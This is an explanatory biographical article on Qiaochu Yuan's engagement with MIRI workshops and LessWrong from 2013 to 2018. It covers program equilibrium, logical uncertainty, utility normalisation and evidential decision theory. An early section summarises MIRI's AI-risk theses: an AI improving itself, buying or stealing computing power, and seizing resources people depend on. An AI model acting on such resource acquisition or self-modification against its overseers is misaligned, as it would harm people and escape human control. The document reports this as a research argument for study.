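# Qiaochu Yuan's early engagement with AI risk: MIRI workshops and LessWrong, 2013–2018

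## Who Qiaochu Yuan was, and what MIRI and LessWrong were doing in 2013

Qiaochu Yuan was a mathematics graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, who took part in some of the earliest mathematical workshops on AI safety in 2013 and 2014. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Berkeley non-profit, held the workshops to study how to make an AI safe when it is far more capable than people, a problem few academics then took seriously. In those years Yuan also wrote about decision theory and reasoning on LessWrong, a web forum with close ties to MIRI, and they posted there until March 2018.

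Many mathematicians knew Yuan from blogs and question-and-answer sites. In December 2014 Yuan became a host of the *n*-Category Café, a group blog on category theory and neighbouring subjects. In *Welcome, Qiaochu!*, Leinster (2014) told readers that they probably already knew Yuan from Yuan's own blog, Annoying Precision, or from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. Yuan also answered questions on Math StackExchange, a sister site open to all levels. In a comment under their LessWrong username, Qiaochu_Yuan, they said they had never written for Arbital, a site for collaborative explanations that had approached them in 2016, because writing on Math StackExchange was "too easy and addictive". Unlike an encyclopaedia-style article, a question there came with a topic and a particular confused person, who often said thank you.

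Yuan showed the same taste when writing on LessWrong. Of the twenty posts that Qiaochu_Yuan published there between April 2013 and March 2018, sixteen take about a minute to read, and several do little more than open a discussion or share a link.

### LessWrong, MIRI and CFAR

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, started both MIRI and LessWrong. MIRI was founded in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until early 2013. For its first four years it consisted of Yudkowsky alone, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. He was working on "Friendly AI", then the name for a highly capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people.

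In 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began writing on a group blog, Overcoming Bias, about how to make one's beliefs more accurate. Yudkowsky moved to his own site, LessWrong, in 2009, after the blog's topics had drifted (Bloom 2019, *A brief history of LessWrong*). His daily essays, the Sequences, drew a large community to the new site. At its peak it had more than 15,000 pageviews a day, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. MIRI regarded the essays as part of its public outreach, along with an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

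The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught reasoning techniques at multi-day workshops. It began as MIRI's rationality training before becoming a separate organisation. MIRI announced the new name in a progress report in May 2012, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Some people were involved with both organisations. Anna Salamon, who led CFAR, had written about the possibility of superhuman AI with Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director. Andrew Critch had just finished a mathematics PhD at Berkeley and was working at CFAR when MIRI listed him and Yuan as participants in its July 2013 workshop.

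Yuan encountered CFAR first, at a workshop in January 2013, and was at a MIRI workshop by April. The first workshop may have led to the second, but Yuan lived in Berkeley and could have met people at MIRI another way.

### The argument for existential risk from AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. LessWrong essays had argued for years that advanced AI poses such a risk, and in May 2013 MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* condensed the case to a page. MIRI's main concern was that nobody, however good their intentions, knew how to build a self-modifying AI with known and stable preferences. It was less worried about malicious people getting hold of AI.

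1. An AI may become far more capable than people, and do so fast. A sufficiently smart AI could improve its own algorithms, or buy or steal computing power, and use the gains to make further gains. MIRI expected this "intelligence explosion" to reach very high levels before the quick improvements ran out.
2. Capability does not guarantee good goals. Great skill at achieving things can go with almost any set of preferences, including a wish for as many paperclips as possible. MIRI's term for this was the orthogonality thesis.
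3. Most goals give an AI a use for the resources that people depend on. Building a galaxy of happy beings takes matter and energy, and so does making paperclips. An AI therefore needs no dislike of people in order to harm them.
4. Human values are complicated, and getting them nearly right may be worth very little. MIRI imagined an alien species that shared almost all human values but was much less prone to boredom. It might spend most of its computing power replaying one excellent experience with slightly different pixel colours.
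5. The goals must therefore be right before the AI becomes powerful, and a list of good-sounding instructions will not do. Told to make people happy, an AI might simply turn their pleasure centres up to maximum. MIRI preferred to have the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and understood themselves better. The resulting goals would then have to survive a very long series of self-modifications unchanged.

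The orthogonality thesis is weaker than it may look, because it concerns only what is possible. A brilliant paperclip maximiser could be possible but unlikely. If the argument works, bad goals are likely because human values are so complex that anyone who does not aim for them with great care will miss. The word "before" in the last step depends on how fast AI improves. If it improved slowly and its makers could keep correcting it, they could repair a goal system that was 90 per cent right. Someone who doubts the intelligence explosion can thus accept much of the rest and still reject the conclusion. MIRI knew that its views were contested, and in its strategy post that April it named orthogonality and the fragility of value among the assumptions that other researchers might not share.

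Some informed outsiders did not share them, or at least not MIRI's conclusions from them. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is a transcript from October 2013 in which Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser answered questions from the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later the head of the AI company Anthropic). Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be built in from the ground up. He thought that the more technical safety work people did, the later in an AI's development they could apply it. Amodei was sceptical that an AI containing a neural-network vision system would necessarily be dangerous, even though nobody could see exactly what such a system was doing inside.

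Yudkowsky largely conceded the point about the vision system. He was content to put a well-understood learning algorithm inside a Friendly AI so long as it only formed beliefs about the world. He was afraid of the parts that chose actions, especially rewriting the AI's own code, where one error could "twist the future purpose of the system". He and Steinhardt still disagreed about testing. Yudkowsky held that thousands of successful trials in simulation reveal little about a superintelligence, because it would operate under conditions the trials never covered. Steinhardt replied that a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked before would not function well enough to become a danger, and he pointed to the brain, which keeps working when it loses a part. Neither persuaded the other, but if Yudkowsky was right, engineers would need stronger assurance than a good test record, and mathematical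 proof was an obvious candidate.

### Why MIRI turned to mathematics

Before 2013 MIRI did research, trained people in rationality and ran the Singularity Summit. By that spring CFAR had taken over the training, and Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching organisation, had bought the Summit. MIRI (2013) said in its strategy post that it would also spend much less effort on outreach, because it was unsure that more publicity would achieve much. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge were also now making the same case to the public, with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

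MIRI still had to decide what sort of research to do. It valued strategic research, meaning the study of how AI will develop and which interventions might help, but found it hard to buy. Few people could do it, and newcomers struggled to catch up because hardly anyone had written the existing analysis down clearly. The philosophical problems of Friendly AI, such as how to extrapolate human values, were so confusing that nobody could yet state them precisely, whereas the mathematical problems could at least be stated. MIRI's main example was the "Löbian obstacle", the difficulty that a theorem of logic creates for an AI that relies on formal proof when it tries to trust a successor that reasons as it does.

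Another advantage of mathematics was that a mathematician could understand such a problem quickly and enjoy working on it without sharing MIRI's view of its importance. In an encouraging first test, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, read and commented on a draft of a result in logic within hours of MIRI posting it.

The result came from a one-week workshop of four people in November 2012, and MIRI decided to hold more of them. It expected most to cost about $5,000 each, which made them a cheap way to find out who was good at this work before hiring anyone. MIRI badly needed to know this, because at the end of 2013 only one of its five full-time staff, Yudkowsky, was a researcher. Muehlhauser gave another reason in the October conversation. He believed that technical problems attracted more capable people than strategy did, and that once they had come he could get them thinking about strategy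 too. Steinhardt was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

MIRI's review of the year partly supports that doubt. Thirty-five researchers attended the five workshops of 2013. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, and only three were assistant professors or more senior faculty. Almost all were under thirty. Yuan, a graduate student, was thus a typical participant, and MIRI concluded that it needed more experienced ones. Muehlhauser also found that the people who thought of the problems as Friendly AI problems made the most progress, which counts somewhat against the hope that any good mathematician could help.

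Yuan's attendance at the workshops is good evidence that MIRI's problems interested them, but much weaker evidence that they accepted the argument that AI poses an existential risk, since MIRI had chosen mathematics partly because participants did not have to accept it.

### What MIRI's leaders expected

MIRI's leaders did not think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities, was only a few years away. In a July 2013 LessWrong thread, *Recent MIRI workshop results?* (2013), Muehlhauser gave a median estimate of about 2065 for its arrival, assuming that science did not come to a general halt. No published progress in AI had ever changed his estimate. Only the 2008 financial crisis had, because the failure of elites to deal with its causes led him to expect less economic growth and therefore a slightly later date.

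He added that Yudkowsky's median was sooner, around 2035 if he remembered correctly. Yudkowsky may not have wanted to stand by that figure. In a March 2016 comment on Econlib, an economics site, he refused to name a year and argued that nobody else had good knowledge of the matter either.

Another commenter in the thread expected AGI by about 2025 and asked what MIRI would do if it agreed. Muehlhauser answered that if MIRI had believed this a year and a half earlier, it would probably have dropped longer-term investments such as CFAR, raised whatever money it could from wealthy people, hired the best mathematicians willing to come, and done almost nothing but in-house research. The forecasts therefore mattered to MIRI's strategy, since small exploratory workshops for graduate students make more sense if AGI is decades away.

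MIRI has since turned to policy. Its 2024 and 2025 papers are about AI governance and include a proposal for an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

### Yuan's activity from 2013 to 2018

Yuan posted mostly in the spring and summer of 2013, the first half of 2014 and early 2018. The gap before 2018 does not necessarily mean that they had lost interest in the subject. According to LessWrong, many core members left around 2013, as life in the Bay Area community and other projects took up their time. Bloom describes a steady decline in 2015 and 2016, before a new team took over the site in 2017.

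- **January 2013:** Yuan attends a CFAR workshop and describes it on LessWrong in *Thoughts on the January CFAR workshop* (2013).
- **April 2013:** They join MIRI's three-week workshop as a visiting researcher and, on 11 April, explain the Löbian obstacle at a MIRI party in San Francisco. MIRI's *Research Workshops* has the July participants under April as well, apparently by mistake, but MIRI (2013) confirms Yuan's presence in its April newsletter.
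- **29 April 2013:** "Privileging the Question", the most upvoted of their posts from these years.
- **8 July 2013:** "Evidential Decision Theory, Selection Bias, and Reference Classes", on the first day of MIRI's July workshop, which Yuan also attends. They teach at a CFAR workshop the same month.
- **18 February 2014:** A look back at their first CFAR workshop, *The January 2013 CFAR workshop* (2014).
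- **3–11 May 2014:** A further MIRI workshop, for people who had attended earlier ones.
- **14 and 19 June 2014:** "What resources have increasing marginal utility?" and "Against utility functions".
- **18 December 2014:** The *n*-Category Café announces Yuan as a host.
- **13 December 2016:** A post in memory of the game theorist Thomas Schelling.
- **20 May 2017:** An announcement of a CFAR workshop in Seattle.
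- **31 January to 30 March 2018:** Six posts, including "Deciphering China's AI Dream" on 18 March and "The Math Learning Experiment" on 21 March.

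## The MIRI workshops of 2013 and 2014

Yuan took part in three MIRI workshops, in April 2013, July 2013 and May 2014. A second copy of MIRI's workshop page has the correct list of the twelve April participants, including Yuan. In June 2013 Yuan also mentioned having attended the April workshop. In July they answered a LessWrong question about that month's workshop and referred to "our current results".

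The workshops led to several papers and reports, but Yuan is not an author of any described here. Their own writing from the workshops consists of a short post about Cantor's theorem and a few comments on whether MIRI should publish its results.

### April 2013: programs that read each other's code

The April workshop produced three projects. In one, the participants improved a principle for how an AI could reason about its own probabilities. In another, they developed Benya Fallenstein's approach to the Löbian obstacle. The third became a paper on cooperation, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). LaVictoire wrote in the LessWrong announcement, which has the same title, that the paper grew out of attempts on the site to formalise decision theory.

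In a prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies interactions between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, described a simple version to Filan (2026), in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Each player either takes $1 or gives the other player $3. If both give, each gets $3, and if both take, each gets $1. If only one gives, the giver gets nothing and the other player gets $4.

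Now suppose that each player submits a program to play for them, and that the programs can read each other's code before they move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could have done better by submitting a different one. Game theorists found a cooperative equilibrium of this kind in the 1980s, using a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperate, but they defect if one copy has an extra space in its code. Programs that simulate each other do not work either, because the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on forever.

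FairBot instead looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is such a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The outcome is much less obvious when two FairBots play each other. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem determines which occurs. By the theorem, a formal system that proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true") also proves P.

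If a system proved □P → P for every P, to show that its own proofs can be trusted, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every P, including the false ones. This is the source of the Löbian obstacle. The theorem helps FairBot, however. Call the two programs FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

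1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
2. If A and B are both provable, then both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can prove each half separately, so □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. Peano arithmetic can carry out the first three steps itself, by inspecting the code. By Löb's theorem it therefore proves A ∧ B. Both programs find the proof they are looking for, and both cooperate.

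Vladimir Slepnev had proved this result earlier, in an unpublished draft. The argument works even if the two programs have different code or are written in different programming languages. It also works for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough.

The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. A program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect sounds even friendlier than FairBot, but two such programs defect against each other. The proof follows the same four steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

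FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. In Oesterheld's version of the game it gets $3 when it could have had $4. Barasz and colleagues think that it should defect, and they compare CooperateBot to a cold virus. The virus could mutate into something nastier and does not, but nobody repays it by going out and infecting their friends. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates if two conditions hold:

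- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- A slightly stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot both meet the two conditions, so PrudentBot cooperates with them. The stronger system is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs it because FairBot defects against DefectBot only because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic cannot show that there is no such proof without also proving its own consistency, which Gödel proved it cannot do. The stronger system can show it, because Peano arithmetic proves that DefectBot defects and would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates.

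Neither PrudentBot nor any other program can be the best against every opponent, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else. Barasz and colleagues also acknowledged that perfect exchange of code is artificial and that the computations might be impossibly long. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

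Six of the twelve April participants wrote the paper. They thank fifteen people, including Yuan, for comments on partial results and drafts. Some of the fifteen were not at the workshop. The acknowledgement does not describe Yuan's comments. A shortened version went to a workshop at AAAI-14, a large AI conference, as MIRI's *New Paper* (2014) announced.

FairBot remains a standard example. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) again derives FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem. Oesterheld has worked on programs that simulate each other and thinks that program games could be quite a literal model of how AI systems from different developers interact.

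### Cantor's theorem as a fact about players

On 30 June 2013 Yuan shared a post from their mathematics blog and explained that the idea had come up while they were thinking about program equilibria at the April workshop (Qiaochu_Yuan (2013), in *[LINK] Cantor's theorem, the prisoner's dilemma, and the halting problem*).

Cantor's theorem can be read as a fact about collections of players where each has a fixed move, cooperate (C) or defect (D), against every player in the collection, including itself. No such collection can contain a contrary player, one that does to each player the opposite of what that player does to itself. A contrary player would have to cooperate with itself if it defected against itself, and defect if it cooperated.

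Three of the programs from the April paper make a small example. Each row gives one program's moves.

| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | **C** | C | C |
| DefectBot | D | **D** | D |
| FairBot | C | D | **C** |

The bold diagonal shows each program's move against itself: C, D, C. Flipping each move gives D, C, D. This differs from CooperateBot's row in the first move, from DefectBot's in the second and from FairBot's in the third, so none of the three programs plays it. Someone could write a fourth program that plays D, C, D against these three, but it would add a row and a column to the table, and the flipped diagonal of the larger table would again match no row.

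The argument also works for infinitely many players. There are always more possible ways of treating the players than there are players, which is nearly the usual form of Cantor's theorem. In *Methods of Proof*, Kun (2015) flips the diagonal of an infinite table of digits in the same way and concludes that there is more than one kind of infinity. Commenting on Yuan's post, Paul Crowley recommended this direct version for people who find the theorem hard to believe, because proof by contradiction can be confusing.

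Another commenter, Quinn, objected that the argument ignores the payoffs and so is not really about the prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, and the argument would work equally well if the players were choosing between red and blue. Thinking of the players as programs is more useful, because it leads to what Yuan called a bonus, a short proof that the halting problem is undecidable. This means that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

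One way to reach this result is to try to write the contrary player. The program reads its opponent's code, simulates how the opponent would play against it, and then makes the opposite move. No player can behave like that, and the program fails when it plays against itself, because each simulation starts another and it never makes a move.

Suppose there were a reliable test for whether a program will stop. The contrary program could run the test first and cooperate with any opponent that would never reach a move when playing a copy of itself. The contrary program would then always make a move, even against its own copy, and that move would have to be the opposite of the one it makes. This is impossible, so there is no such test.

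Yuan called the interpretation "cute" and suggested that readers might use it to persuade a mathematically inclined friend to attend a future workshop. So two months after the April workshop, Yuan was happy to help MIRI recruit. They used an attractive piece of mathematics to do this, which was also how MIRI hoped to interest mathematicians, and the post makes no argument about the dangers of AI.

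### July 2013: the cost of learning from examples

The eight people at the July workshop worked on the Löbian obstacle and on Abram Demski's earlier research into how an AI should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not proved. The main result, according to MIRI, concerned two types of statement:

- A **Π1 statement** has the form "every number n has property P", where a computer can check P for any particular n. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One counterexample would refute it, but no amount of checking cases would prove it.
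- A **Π2 statement** has the form "for every n there is an m such that...", again with a property that a computer can check. An example is the twin prime conjecture, that beyond every number there is a prime p for which p + 2 is also prime. Checking cases cannot even refute this one, because the next pair may always lie further on.

If an AI checks case after case of a true Π1 statement and never finds an exception, it seems reasonable that its probability for the statement should approach 1. This would also help with the Löbian obstacle. The consistency of a set of axioms is a Π1 statement ("no number encodes a proof of a contradiction"), so the AI would gradually come to trust its own axioms, even though it could not prove them consistent.

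Will Sawin and Demski found a drawback to this. If the AI's probabilities also satisfy some plausible coherence rules, and a computer can approximate them ever more closely, then some short, true Π2 statements get probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. MIRI's *New report* (December 2014) gives the result in this form.

This can happen with a statement that refers to itself. Let G be the statement "the AI's probability for G falls below 1 per cent infinitely often". G is a Π2 statement because it means that after every step of the calculation there is a later step at which the probability is below 1 per cent.

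1. Suppose that G is false. Then from some step onwards, say step 1,000, the AI's probability for G stays at 1 per cent or more.
2. "The probability for G stays at 1 per cent or more after step 1,000" is then a true Π1 statement, so the AI becomes certain of it.
3. That statement contradicts G. A coherent AI must therefore let its probability for G go to zero, and the probability cannot do this while staying at 1 per cent or more.
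4. So G is true, and the AI's probability for it keeps falling below 1 per cent. Wherever the probability finally settles, it is no higher than 1 per cent.

The same argument works with any smaller figure in place of 1 per cent. An AI that learned simple generalisations perfectly would therefore be almost certain that some true statements were false. This is a serious fault in a system whose probabilities are supposed to express its uncertainty.

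MIRI credits the report to Sawin and Demski, who wrote it that July. MIRI released it seventeen months later. Several of the technical reports from the December 2013 workshop also built on work from July, according to MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). Yuan did not attend the December workshop.

### The July argument about publishing

Shortly after the July workshop, a LessWrong user asked how it had gone in the thread *Recent MIRI workshop results?* Yuan replied that it had gone well and that "some cool stuff happened", but would not say more for the moment because Yudkowsky wanted the participants to be more cautious about making workshop results public. Muehlhauser was not sure that "more cautious" was true. He said MIRI ought to debate publishing one of the July results, just as it had debated publishing an earlier result in probabilistic logic.

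This worried some readers. One asked whether MIRI doubted that the result was correct or that it was safe to spread. Another suspected that MIRI was overestimating the importance of its ideas by thinking they were close to being useful for building an AGI. A third user defended the caution, arguing that a modest result can do modest harm, so MIRI could weigh that harm without believing the result was major.

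Yuan answered the suspicion with "Not quite". They had shared a version of the concern at first, but "making something public is an irreversible decision". Yuan reasoned that when people are reasonably uncertain whether to publish something, they lose little by waiting to discuss it further. Yuan considered the risk of overestimating the results "pretty minor". The risk of *appearing* to overestimate them might be worse, so Yuan wondered whether they should have raised the subject at all.

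The critic called this reasonable and suggested a fixed waiting period, which is a good amendment. Yuan's argument justifies a short delay, since MIRI can publish next month what it holds back today but can never take a publication back. It is a much weaker argument for a long delay. The critic also pointed out that MIRI would need substantial published results if it wanted academics to join in or take its concerns about AI seriously.

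Muehlhauser had been a few doors away from the workshop and did not yet know what the result was. He said MIRI's earlier safety discussions had not been about whether some result was "maybe 3% of the AGI puzzle" and the strategic issues were more subtle, but he did not say what they were. Nobody in the thread identified the result. If it was Sawin and Demski's, MIRI did not keep it secret, because Demski discussed it in a blog post before the report came out.

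Yuan evidently thought that publishing such mathematics might do harm, and that this possibility justified a delay. They did not say what the harm would be or how likely it was, so it is hard to tell from their comments how large they thought the risk from AI was.

### May 2014: an AI that is unsure what people want

The nine participants in the May 2014 workshop worked on problems related to Friendly AI. In *New report* (2014), dated 30 May, MIRI introduced the first technical report, Fallenstein and Stiennon's *Loudness* (2014), and said that others were in progress. *Loudness* describes a problem that the participants had discussed.

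The problem arises even if someone manages to give an AI a goal such as "do what we would want if we were smarter and had thought for longer". The AI will still be unsure what people would want. It can't simply give each possibility a probability and maximise expected utility, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. A utility function scores outcomes so that better ones get higher numbers, and doubling all the scores leaves the preferences they describe unchanged.

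Fallenstein and Stiennon use the example of an AI that does not know whether to make paperclips or staples. Suppose it gives paperclips a probability of 60 per cent and staples 40 per cent, and can make only one of them. If success scores 1 in either case, paperclips have an expected utility of 0.6 and staples 0.4, so the AI makes paperclips. If success with staples scores 2 instead, staples have an expected utility of 0.8 and the AI makes staples, even though the preferences and probabilities have not changed.

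The report's partial solution is to rescale every utility function to run from 0 to 1 and to combine each one's probability and original scale into a single weight, its "loudness". In the second case above, multiplying probability by scale gives 0.6 for paperclips and 0.8 for staples. Dividing each product by their sum gives loudnesses of about 0.43 and 0.57. The probabilities and original scales affect the AI's choice only through these two loudnesses.

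This makes the problem tidier but doesn't solve it, because somebody still has to choose the loudnesses. People may have intuitions about how probable a set of preferences is, but Fallenstein and Stiennon doubted that people's intuitions about how strong one set is compared with another are as good. The difficulty is worse if the AI is trying to learn another agent's preferences from that agent's behaviour, since there may be no fact about whether the agent's preferences under one hypothesis are "twice as strong" as under another.

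## Yuan's arguments about decision theory and utility functions

On 8 July 2013, the day MIRI's July workshop began, Yuan published "Evidential Decision Theory, Selection Bias, and Reference Classes" on LessWrong. The post defends evidential decision theory, one of the two main theories of rational choice, against a standard objection. Commenters objected strongly, above all Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference. A year later, Yuan wrote a much shorter post criticising people for using utility functions to think about their own ethics.

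### The smoking lesion

Both theories recommend the act with the highest expected utility, but they use different probabilities to calculate it.

- **Evidential decision theory (EDT)** maximises Σ P(o | a) U(o). Here U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and P(o | a) is its probability given the news that the agent performs act a.
- **Causal decision theory (CDT)** maximises Σ P(o | do(a)) U(o). The "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that something sets the act to a from outside, whatever would normally have led to it.

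In the smoking lesion problem, a brain lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to get cancer. Smoking itself is harmless. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 20% of people have the lesion, and that 90% of them smoke, against 20% of everyone else. Cancer strikes 80% of people with the lesion and 5% of people without it. Out of 1,000 people:

| | With lesion | Without lesion | Total | Get cancer |
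|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 180 | 160 | 340 | 152 (45%) |
| Non-smokers | 20 | 640 | 660 | 48 (7%) |

Learning that someone smokes therefore raises their probability of cancer to 45%. But neither making all 1,000 people smoke nor stopping them all from smoking would change who has a lesion, so 200 of them (20%) would get cancer either way.

If the pleasure of smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer has a utility of −100, EDT appears to assign about −44 to smoking and about −7 to abstaining, so it recommends abstaining. CDT assigns −19 to smoking and −20 to abstaining, so it recommends smoking. Yuan agreed that CDT seems right here.

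EDT looks better to many people in Newcomb's problem. There are two boxes, an open one holding $1,000 and a closed one. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. An EDT agent takes only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the $1 million is inside. A CDT agent takes both, because the choice can no longer change the contents, and usually leaves with $1,000.

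### Yuan's defence of EDT

Yuan thought that the agent who abstains in the smoking lesion problem has made a mistake about evidence, and that correcting it should not in principle require giving up EDT. One of Yuan's examples was throwing away expensive things. Rich people presumably do this more often than poor people, so a naive EDT agent who does not know their bank balance might throw away a watch to make it more likely that they are rich. But the agent knows that they are considering this because of that calculation, not because they are rich.

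Yuan called the error a kind of selection bias. The naive agent treats themselves as a random draw from all the people who have performed the act, which in the table means the 340 smokers, more than half of whom have the lesion.

The same error can be described as choosing the wrong reference class, the set of cases from which an agent draws their statistics. Yuan asked what would happen if everyone in the smoking lesion problem were a naive EDT agent who did not know whether they had the lesion. None of them would smoke, so the smokers who produced the 45% figure must be some other kind of person or must know about their lesions. If the agents drew statistics only from each other, smoking would no longer tell them anything about the lesion, and they would have no reason to abstain. If everyone follows the advice not to smoke, the correlation behind it disappears, an observation Yuan thought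 came from Yudkowsky.

It would be a stronger argument if everyone really did use EDT.

A lone EDT agent among ordinary smokers still has to decide how much those smokers resemble it. Yuan admitted in a reply that it was unclear how such an agent should learn from people who are similar but not identical to it. The post suggested using "sufficiently similar" agents in "sufficiently similar circumstances", which leaves that question open.

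Philosophers already had a different answer, the "tickle defense". If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge, or tickle, then an agent who notices the urge already has evidence of the lesion. Smoking adds no further evidence, so the EDT agent may as well smoke. Yuan liked that this uses more of the agent's information but considered it a patch on the general problem of reference classes. Yuan also disliked that a more elaborate version, the "meta-tickle defense", recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

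The defence also depends on how well people know their own desires. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has suggested that agents unaware of their desire to smoke would discover it by deliberating. Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, pointing out that, according to many popular psychological theories, people can act on desires they do not know they have.

Yuan did not know what a better EDT would look like and said that they had not thought about it much. They suspected that it would resemble one of two theories from the LessWrong community:

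- **Timeless decision theory (TDT)**, Yudkowsky's proposal, tells an agent to choose as if settling what their decision procedure outputs everywhere it runs, including inside a predictor's model of them.
- **Updateless decision theory (UDT)**, from Wei Dai, tells an agent to follow the policy that would have looked best before they observed anything.

Yuan found UDT "mysterious" and had not yet found a good explanation of it. They also considered AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, but AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment and so cannot represent the possibility that it has a lesion. People around MIRI were actively discussing these topics, but in the post Yuan was trying to get the theory of choice right and did not connect it to any danger from AI.

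### Shpitser's objection from HIV treatment

Shpitser thought that EDT failed on much more ordinary problems. In his example, doctors give HAART, a combination of drugs for HIV, to patients who are already very sick, so treated patients die more often even though the treatment helps. An agent who only compares the death rates of treated and untreated patients would withhold the drugs.

His full example has two rounds of treatment and four recorded variables:

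- **A0** is whether the patient gets HAART at the start, which is decided at random.
- **L0** is the patient's vital signs some time later.
- **A1** is whether a doctor then gives HAART, following a known policy based on the vital signs.
- **Y** is whether the patient dies.

The patient's underlying health affects both L0 and Y, but nobody records it.

More invented numbers show the difficulty. Half the patients are robust and half are frail. Without HAART, 20% of the robust patients and 60% of the frail ones die, and each round of treatment lowers the death rate in either group by 5 percentage points. Robust patients who get the first round have good vital signs afterwards, and everyone else has bad ones. The doctor gives the second round to 80% of patients with bad signs and 20% of patients with good signs.

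| Method | Death rate with both rounds | Death rate with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the raw records | 42% | 40% |
| Compare only patients with bad vital signs | 50% | 40% |
| Use the g-formula (below) | 30% | 40% |

Both rounds together actually cut deaths from 40% to 30%. This effect doesn't show in the raw records because the second round goes mostly to frail patients. Conditioning on L0 to correct for this, by comparing patients with the same vital signs, makes HAART look even worse. Anyone whose signs are still bad after the first round must be frail, whereas bad signs in an untreated patient give no information about frailty. Holding L0 fixed also removes any effect the first round has through the vital signs.

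The g-formula, a standard tool of causal inference, gets the right answer:

P(Y | do(A0, A1)) = Σ P(Y | A0, L0, A1) P(L0 | A0), summed over the values of L0.

It weights each vital-signs group by its share of the patients who had the same first treatment. Half of the patients given the first round have good signs and half have bad ones. With both rounds, 10% of patients with good signs and 50% of those with bad signs die, which averages to 30%.

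Yuan first replied that they obviously couldn't give the right answer if it depended on information Shpitser had specified they didn't have. This was a mistake, since the g-formula never uses the patient's underlying health. Yuan also said that people with real problems can get more information. Shpitser answered that in medicine you often have one bad dataset and must draw conclusions from it.

Yuan's other reply was better. They said that the patients who happened to receive HAART are the wrong reference class for deciding whether to prescribe it, because there may be confounders, hidden factors that affect both treatment and outcome. That is right, but picking a better class from the records does not solve the problem. In the invented example, 42% of patients with both rounds die overall, 50% of those with bad signs and 10% of those with good signs. The agent can get the correct rate of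 30% only by reweighting the two groups, and it needs to know how the data arose to choose the weights.

### Whether EDT can borrow causal knowledge

A commenter called nsheppard defended EDT by arguing that it requires the probability that *this* patient dies if *I* prescribe HAART, which nobody sensible would estimate by counting records blindly. If half the records were about hamsters, an EDT agent would throw them out. An agent who prescribes the second round after seeing only the vital signs has no other information about the patient's health, so the choice gives no further evidence about it. EDT and CDT then recommend the same treatment.

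Shpitser replied that this borrows causal theory and calls the result EDT. He gave the example of two causal chains, a → b → c and a ← b ← c, which can produce the same probabilities for a, b and c, although changing a affects c only in the first. An agent therefore can't calculate what an intervention would do from those probabilities alone. It also needs causal knowledge, and in Shpitser's view an agent who uses that knowledge is following CDT.

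He was right that the records are not enough, but the conclusion about EDT does not quite follow, because EDT uses the agent's own probabilities, which can reflect the agent's beliefs about causes. And nsheppard's version is not just CDT renamed, because it still takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

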